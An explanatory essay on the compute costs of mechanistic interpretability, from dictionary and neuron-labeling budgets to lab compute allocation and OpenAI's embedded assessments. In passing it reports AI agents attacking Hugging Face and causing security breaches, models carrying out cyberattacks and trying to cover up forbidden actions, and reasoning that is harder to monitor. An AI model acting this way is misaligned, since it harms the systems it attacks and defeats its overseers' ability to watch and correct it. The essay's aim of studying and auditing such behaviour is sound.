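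Sharing dictionaries between layers made them slightly worse. The unexplained variance rose by about 1.5 percentage points, and running the model on the reconstructions increased its loss by about 0.6 percentage points more than with separate dictionaries. Automated readability scores hardly changed. A small dictionary for every layer, trained with the same total compute, did worse than the shared ones, raising the largest model's loss by 8.1%, compared with 6.4% for the shared dictionaries. Using one dictionary for the whole model saved the most compute but gave the worst results.

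If the same saving were possible for Qwen3-32B, the example above would take about 1,000 H100-hours instead of 2,150. The saving may not hold at that size, since Qwen3-32B has over 30 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues also note that researchers still have to establish what structure is preserved when dictionaries are shared or moved between layers. In Ghilardi's experiments, a typical feature was most active at one layer and less active at neighboring layers, which suggests that the shared features were real. Sharing is probably harder for transcoders, because each one has to reproduce what a particular MLP computes.

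Researchers can also reuse dictionaries across versions of a model. Ghilardi's team cites work in which dictionaries trained on the base versions of Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 also worked on the chat versions. The team also cites its own earlier work, in which a dictionary for one layer was a useful starting point for another layer's dictionary. The transfer isn't perfect, since Google DeepMind's dictionaries got better at detecting harmful requests after further training on chat data. Shone and Dunlap found that descriptions of neurons can also carry over to fine-tuned models.

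None of this evidence covers separately trained models. Nothing makes two such models store the same concept in the same direction, even if their residual streams have the same width, so a dictionary for one will generally be useless for the other. Each new generation of models therefore needs its own dictionaries, and Neuronpedia lists separate ones for Gemma 4, Qwen3, Qwen 3.5, Olmo 3, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3.

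### From training dictionaries to describing neurons

If agents study the neurons directly, as Cammarata proposes, the cost depends mainly on the number of neurons and how much work the agents do on each one.

Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each of its 64 layers, or about 1.64 million. In dense models, the number of neurons grows more slowly than the number of parameters, because each neuron's reading and writing vectors are longer in a wider model. Gemma 3 27B has about 27 times as many parameters as Gemma 3 1B but only 7.4 times as many neurons. Mixture-of-experts models have more neurons for their size. Kimi K2, a Moonshot AI model with about a trillion parameters, has roughly 60 layers, 384 experts per layer and 2,048 neurons per expert, or about 47 million neurons.

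The table below assumes a price of $1 per million tokens, counting both what the agent reads and what it writes. At 50,000 tokens per neuron, an agent could read some examples and write a description. A million tokens per neuron would also allow experiments and a search for counterexamples. These rates are illustrative, not Goodfire's actual costs.

| Model | Neurons | 50,000 tokens each (5 cents) | 1 million tokens each ($1) |
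|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.64 million | $82,000 | $1.6 million |
| Trillion-parameter mixture of experts | 47 million | $2.4 million | $47 million |

Describing each neuron's positive and negative activations separately could double these figures. Testing the descriptions would cost extra, and Neuronpedia warns that scoring them is even more expensive than having a frontier model write them.

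Finding the text that activates each neuron takes comparatively little compute. Running a model with 3 billion active parameters over 10 billion tokens, the size of the corpus Tigges and colleagues used, takes about $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or a little over 40 H100-hours.

The main saving over dictionaries probably comes from having fewer units to describe. Transcoders with 262,144 features in each of Qwen3-32B's 64 layers would have 16.8 million features in total, ten times the model's number of neurons. Training them on a billion tokens would take about 720 H100-hours, or roughly $2,200 at an illustrative $3 per hour. Describing every feature at 5 cents each would cost about $840,000. A real project would use more text and try many settings, but even 50 times as much training would cost about $110,000.

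Labeling neurons can still take a lot of compute. If the agent runs on a model with 30 billion active parameters, processing a million tokens takes about $6 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Processing that many tokens for every neuron in Qwen3-32B would take about $10^{23}$ FLOP, which is more than the lower estimate for all of Gemma Scope.

A researcher can explain one behavior without describing the whole model. At $1 per neuron, describing the roughly 100 neurons that Arora and colleagues needed to control subject-verb agreement would cost $100. Describing all the neurons that Gemma 3 27B needs for a single token would cost about $286,000, based on inneratom-ai's neuron count. Later tokens would use some of the same neurons, so each would cost less.

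The price of this work is falling quickly. According to CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (August 2026), a given level of language-model capability costs about a thirtieth of what it did a year earlier. Another fall of that size would cut the $1.6 million for Qwen3-32B to about $55,000, if today's agents are good enough. Dictionary training probably won't get cheaper as fast. Agents get cheaper partly because smaller models can now do the same work, but the model under study stays the same size.

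Describing features may not require a frontier model. Neuronpedia's developers gave dictionary features to the verbalizers of natural language autoencoders, which are cheaper to run, and got passable explanations for some of them. They don't know why this works and urge great caution.

### The budget of a small project

The transcoder comparison by Shabalin and Piotrowski, a small team, used far less compute. They put the total for their published experiments at about 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours, though the items they list add up to slightly less.

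Training transcoders accounts for about three-quarters of the listed hours. A typical run for a single layer took about three hours on one H200, but the team needed many runs to compare sizes, sparsity levels and random starting values. They used about 300 hours on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, 140 on transcoders for all of its layers, and 225 to 350 on the JumpReLU versions. Recording activations for the classification tests took 75 hours, and those tests also needed several thousand CPU hours. The attribution graphs took 65 hours, and all the other experiments together took less than 100.

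The team also made 50,000 to 80,000 calls to Claude models to judge how readable the units were, and about 23,000 more to test whether a neuron's activations fall into distinct groups. The calls would cost $660 to $930 if each used 3,000 tokens at $3 per million, and the chips would cost $3,000 to $3,600 at $3 per hour. These figures leave out salaries, exploratory runs, and the cost of training most of the transcoders that the team studied, which Google DeepMind and other groups had already paid.

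## Whether compute is what holds interpretability back

Compute is the binding constraint on interpretability if increasing it would speed progress more than increasing any other input, with the rest held fixed. The other main inputs are good ideas, trained researchers, access to the models worth studying, and tests that distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. Some useful interpretability studies cost a few thousand dollars, while complete dictionaries for a frontier model could take more compute than training it did, but neither fact shows whether compute is the binding constraint.

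If $P$ is the rate of progress and $C$ is compute, one can compare inputs by their elasticities. For compute, the elasticity is

$$\varepsilon_C = \frac{\partial \ln P}{\partial \ln C}$$

or roughly the percentage by which progress speeds up when compute grows by 1%. Suppose it is 0.2 for compute and 0.5 for researchers. Doubling the compute would speed up progress by about 15%, and doubling the number of researchers would speed it up by about 41%. Researchers would then be the binding constraint, although more chips would still help. Nobody has measured these numbers for interpretability, so the evidence has to come from particular cases, such as a team that had plenty of chips and still got stuck.

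What limits progress can also change. Suppose a team can train 100 dictionaries a month but can properly evaluate only five. With twice as many chips, it could train 200 but still evaluate only five. If someone invented a fast and trustworthy test, chips might become the constraint.

### The case for compute

One argument that interpretability needs more compute is that much of a large model remains unexplored. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The 30 million apparently includes latents that never activate, since only about 12 million in the largest dictionary ever did. If the guess of a billion is right, Anthropic had found closer to 1% of the concepts than 3%.

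Even incomplete dictionaries for a large model would take a lot of compute. Gemma Scope used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives a speculative estimate of $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for training o1, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model. At the same ratio, dictionaries for o1 would take $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. That is about 4.2 million H100-hours at 40% of peak speed, or $12.5 million at an illustrative $3 per hour.

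Some of what researchers most want to study may also appear only in large models. Claude 3.5 Haiku planned its rhymes, while open models with up to 14 billion parameters mostly didn't build a line toward the rhyme. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down is a more pressing example. Lindsey cites an OpenAI report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But studying a large model doesn't always take much compute, since fitting a Jacobian lens takes little even for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

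Agents may provide the best argument that compute holds interpretability back, because they let a laboratory use chips for work that would otherwise take researchers' time. The agents could always run more experiments on a neuron, however many they had already run. If agents became as good at this work as people, laboratories would be short of compute rather than researchers.

People in the field rarely say that compute matters most. In the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Daniel Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire discuss it as one of three basic inputs, along with models and algorithms. Sharkey and colleagues write that the field needs both better methods and wider use of its current ones. More chips would help with the wider use. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, but also wrote that researchers could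 study many parts of it without huge amounts of compute.

### How laboratories divide their chips

A frontier laboratory has enough chips for almost any interpretability project, but its interpretability team has to compete for them with other experiments and with customers who pay to use the models. Epoch AI finds that most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to experiments, such as testing whether a new algorithm still works at larger scale.

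OpenAI once promised to protect safety research from this competition. In July 2023 it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Automated interpretability was part of the team's plan. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Leike also said OpenAI had not kept the pledge, and that Sam Altman then reaffirmed it as at least 20% of computing resources for safety measures.

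The first version of the pledge was a share of a fixed stock of chips. If a company's compute tripled every year, a fifth of what it had in mid-2023 would be about 0.7% of what it had in mid-2026. The second version is a share of all the company's compute, but "safety measures" could include filters that screen users' requests. Neither version set a specific amount for interpretability. Leike's complaint is still the clearest public evidence that a safety team inside a frontier laboratory ran short of chips.

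Outsiders have had little information to check such promises against. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they allocate compute, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own allocation. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that every company log all its workloads in GPU-hours so that auditors can check the published totals. In their made-up example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute normally and 20% under an agreement to slow down. They estimate that robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

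Interpretability would be hard to classify in such a log, because finding out why a training run went wrong may make the model safer but may also make the next model more capable.

An agreement to slow down could free a great deal of compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, the same move reduces it to 14%. These results depend on an assumption about how much useful safety knowledge a given amount of compute produces. Nobody knows that figure for interpretability, and without it we can't say that compute is what holds the field back.

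### Tests, ideas and people

In September 2025, Neel Nanda advised newcomers that people can learn mechanistic interpretability on their own with modest compute. Nanda suggested starting with projects of one to five days and renting a chip when a free online one is no longer enough. This is good evidence that a beginner doesn't need a large budget, but weaker evidence about the field as a whole, because Nanda was recommending projects that give quick results, and work on the hardest questions may not give them.

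A bigger obstacle is that researchers don't agree on when an explanation is good enough. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue, the participants argued about how much of a model's performance an explanation must account for. One thought an explanation of a large model would need to account for about 99%. By their rough calculation, an explanation that covered less than 98% of GPT-4's performance, relative to a baseline of simple word statistics, would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. A 90% explanation might therefore cover only things like grammar and leave out whatever made GPT-4 more capable and possibly more dangerous.

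Another participant thought 99% was unrealistic. Models may consist of many simple rules that interact in messy ways, and switching off one part to test an explanation also disturbs the others. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could study directly. At the time, one of the best explanations of a single attention head accounted for 77% of its effect, and a more specific version accounted for 30–40%. The participants disagreed about whether that was a success.

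Dictionaries had the same problem. Bushnaq complained in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) that sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations badly, and Nanda replied that the field didn't know how to evaluate the autoencoders' quality. Leo Gao suggested also measuring whether researchers can say exactly when each latent is active. Since then, researchers have found that some popular quality scores hardly distinguish trained dictionaries from partly random ones.

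Without a trustworthy way to test explanations, more compute mostly produces more candidates. Agents make this problem worse. If they described all 1.64 million neurons in Qwen3-32B and 95% of the descriptions were right, 82,000 would be wrong, and we would have no reliable way to tell which.

The field also lacks ideas for some basic problems. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies one that would remain even with a perfect list of features. Because of superposition, one feature's writing vector often overlaps by accident with the reading vector of an unrelated feature. A feature for the Danube might seem to affect a feature for tax law, even though the two are never active together. Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are useless or harmful to the model.

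A larger dictionary doesn't remove these accidental connections. A dictionary with ten times as many features has about 100 times as many possible connections, and a researcher would still have to find the ones that matter. Turner and colleagues study the problem in a single-layer transformer, scoring each connection by how much it affects the output and whether it helps. This takes very little compute because the difficulty is conceptual.

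A good idea can also replace a lot of compute. In ByteDance's cross-layer transcoders, switching to TopK helped more than doubling the number of features. But researchers often need compute to find out which ideas work. TopK's advantage over an older rule might have disappeared in larger models, so someone had to train transcoders on those models to check.

Trained people are scarce too. Amodei wrote that the field needed many more independent and academic researchers. Nanda told newcomers that researchers learning to run and debug experiments can get feedback in minutes or hours, but that feedback on whether a research idea was good takes months. More compute can speed up the first kind of learning more easily than the second.

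### OpenAI, Goodfire and access to closed models

Most of these methods require a model's weights or at least its activations, so researchers outside the companies can't apply them to Claude or GPT-6. They can study open models instead, which Epoch AI finds trail the frontier by a roughly constant interval. Open models are good enough for many scientific questions, but they don't help explain why a particular closed model broke into a company's systems.

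Before 2026, outside testers mainly studied how closed models behaved. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, testers of GPT-5 received early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and some of the company's own results. In September 2026, after OpenAI's AI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems.

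OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the first agreements on November 16, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The first three are research organizations that test AI systems for dangerous or misaligned behavior. Depending on the assessment, OpenAI gives these groups access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and the researchers responsible. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reproduces the terms (Mowshowitz, 2026).

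Goodfire's staff will analyze the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which a team of six will check whether models try to undermine human control.

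OpenAI will also provide the tools and compute for Apollo's independent tests. A group doing this kind of work on a closed model has to ask for access even if it has its own chips, and the access may come with the chips it needs.

Critics say the access is much narrower than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

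The public may learn less from Goodfire's work than from Apollo's. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavorable. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. It could still produce useful interpretability research, perhaps more than a formal audit would, but it is weaker as independent oversight.

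OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire, which Anthropic backs. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Altman and other leaders spoke to the startup several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. Altman was especially interested in Cammarata's work on neurons, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could become more valuable on its own.

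The price suggests OpenAI thought its interpretability researchers needed more than chips. At $3 per hour each, $5 billion would pay for about 190,000 H100s for a year, or 400 times the compute in the estimate for o1's dictionaries. OpenAI was apparently willing to spend that much on people, methods and software instead. The comparison is loose, because buyers often pay in shares and the price of an AI startup in 2026 also reflected investors' enthusiasm. Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026) put Goodfire's value at $1.25 billion in February, when the company raised $150 million.

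### What a university, a startup and a frontier laboratory lack

The times below are for a university group with eight H100s, assuming that it runs them around the clock and that the job fits in their memory.

| Job | H100-hours | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, with 25 sequences | Less than 1 | 5 minutes |
| Natural language autoencoder for one layer of Gemma 3 27B | 576 | 3 days |
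| Example dictionaries for every layer of Qwen3-32B | 2,150 | 11 days |
| Gemma Scope | 43,000 | 7 months |
| Dictionaries for o1, at Gemma Scope's ratio | 4.2 million | 59 years |

The group could do the first three jobs, although Anthropic's team used 16 chips for the autoencoder. It could in principle redo Gemma Scope if it could store 20 pebibytes of activations. Memory would become a problem before time did. An open model with 405 billion parameters takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the group couldn't load the model at that precision. For studies of small and medium-sized open models, the group is more likely to be short of good ideas and experienced people than of chips. Hardware may well be the main limit on studying the largest open models, while for closed models the main limit is access.

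A startup such as Goodfire can afford more compute. The $12.5 million for o1's dictionaries would be about 8% of what it raised in February, so it could pay for one such project, but not for the hundreds of trial runs that usually come before a good one. It would also need the model's owner to give it access. With that access, compute probably matters more to a startup than to either of the others, since its method depends on agents that could use almost any budget.

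A frontier laboratory has both the weights and the chips, so if its interpretability team is short of compute, managers have decided to use the chips elsewhere, as Leike said happened at OpenAI. But teams with ample compute, including Google DeepMind's, have given up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's team did so partly because the company needs to investigate incidents, such as its models carrying out real cyberattacks or trying to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to find out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which usually doesn't require a complete dictionary.

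Whether compute is the main obstacle also depends on the goal. Researchers usually have enough compute to audit one behavior, and the hard part is showing that they haven't missed anything important. Fully reverse engineering a frontier model would certainly take enormous compute. But even with unlimited chips, researchers would have no agreed definition of a complete explanation, no general way to explain why attention heads attend where they do, and no method for understanding loose combinations of hundreds of neurons.

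Amodei's forecasts fall between these two goals. In 2025 he expected interpretability to become a reliable "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, and gave Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. That requires methods that seldom miss anything, though not an understanding of every feature. But in the auditing test with a planted motive, agents that had a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data usually failed. Amodei also warned that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before interpretability was ready.

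### Shared tools and public money

Published tools such as Gemma Scope save other groups compute. Ayonrinde and Lindsey released the code for their improved Jacobian lens, along with a set of fitted lenses and an online demonstration for Qwen 3.6 27B. Such releases don't help outsiders study closed models.

The National Deep Inference Fabric lets researchers share the large models themselves. The US National Science Foundation gave the project, led by Northeastern University, $9 million in 2024. The project keeps large open models, including Llama 3.1 405B, running on shared machines. A researcher writes a short program that reads or changes the model's activations, sends it over the internet and gets back the results. Many people can therefore use one copy of a model that none of them could load on their own hardware. If the whole grant went to renting H100s at $3 per hour, it would pay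 for 3 million hours, less than the estimate for o1's dictionaries alone. The project can support many small experiments, but it couldn't produce dictionaries for a frontier model.

A company could offer something similar for a closed model without releasing the weights. In 2023, GovAI's *Structured Access for Third Party Research* proposed giving outside researchers the minimum access they need for a study, for example through a special programming interface. For interpretability, the interface would have to let researchers read and change the model's activations. Companies may be reluctant to offer this, since activations reveal more about a model than its output text does.

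*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a 2025 policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, makes three recommendations to the US government. The first is to make interpretability a strategic priority in the national plan for AI research, so that Congress can fund it through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the defense research agency. The memo suggests grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy interpretability tools once they exist. The second recommendation is for agencies to sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups to look for security weaknesses in AI systems and try to fix them. The third is to prefer interpretable systems when the government buys AI for high-stakes uses, by counting a lack of understanding of how a system works as part of its cost.

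The memo includes no budget or estimate of how much compute researchers would need. Its research agreements could be the most useful part for outside groups if they came with access to closed models. Amodei favored lighter rules that would require companies to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also argued that controls on chip exports to China could give the United States a one- or two-year lead, and that it could use part of that time for interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

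The Federation of American Scientists also suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standard measures of interpretability, though it concedes that this may be premature. The federation's third recommendation depends on these measures, because until they exist, an official choosing the more interpretable of two AI systems will have little to go on except the sellers' claims.
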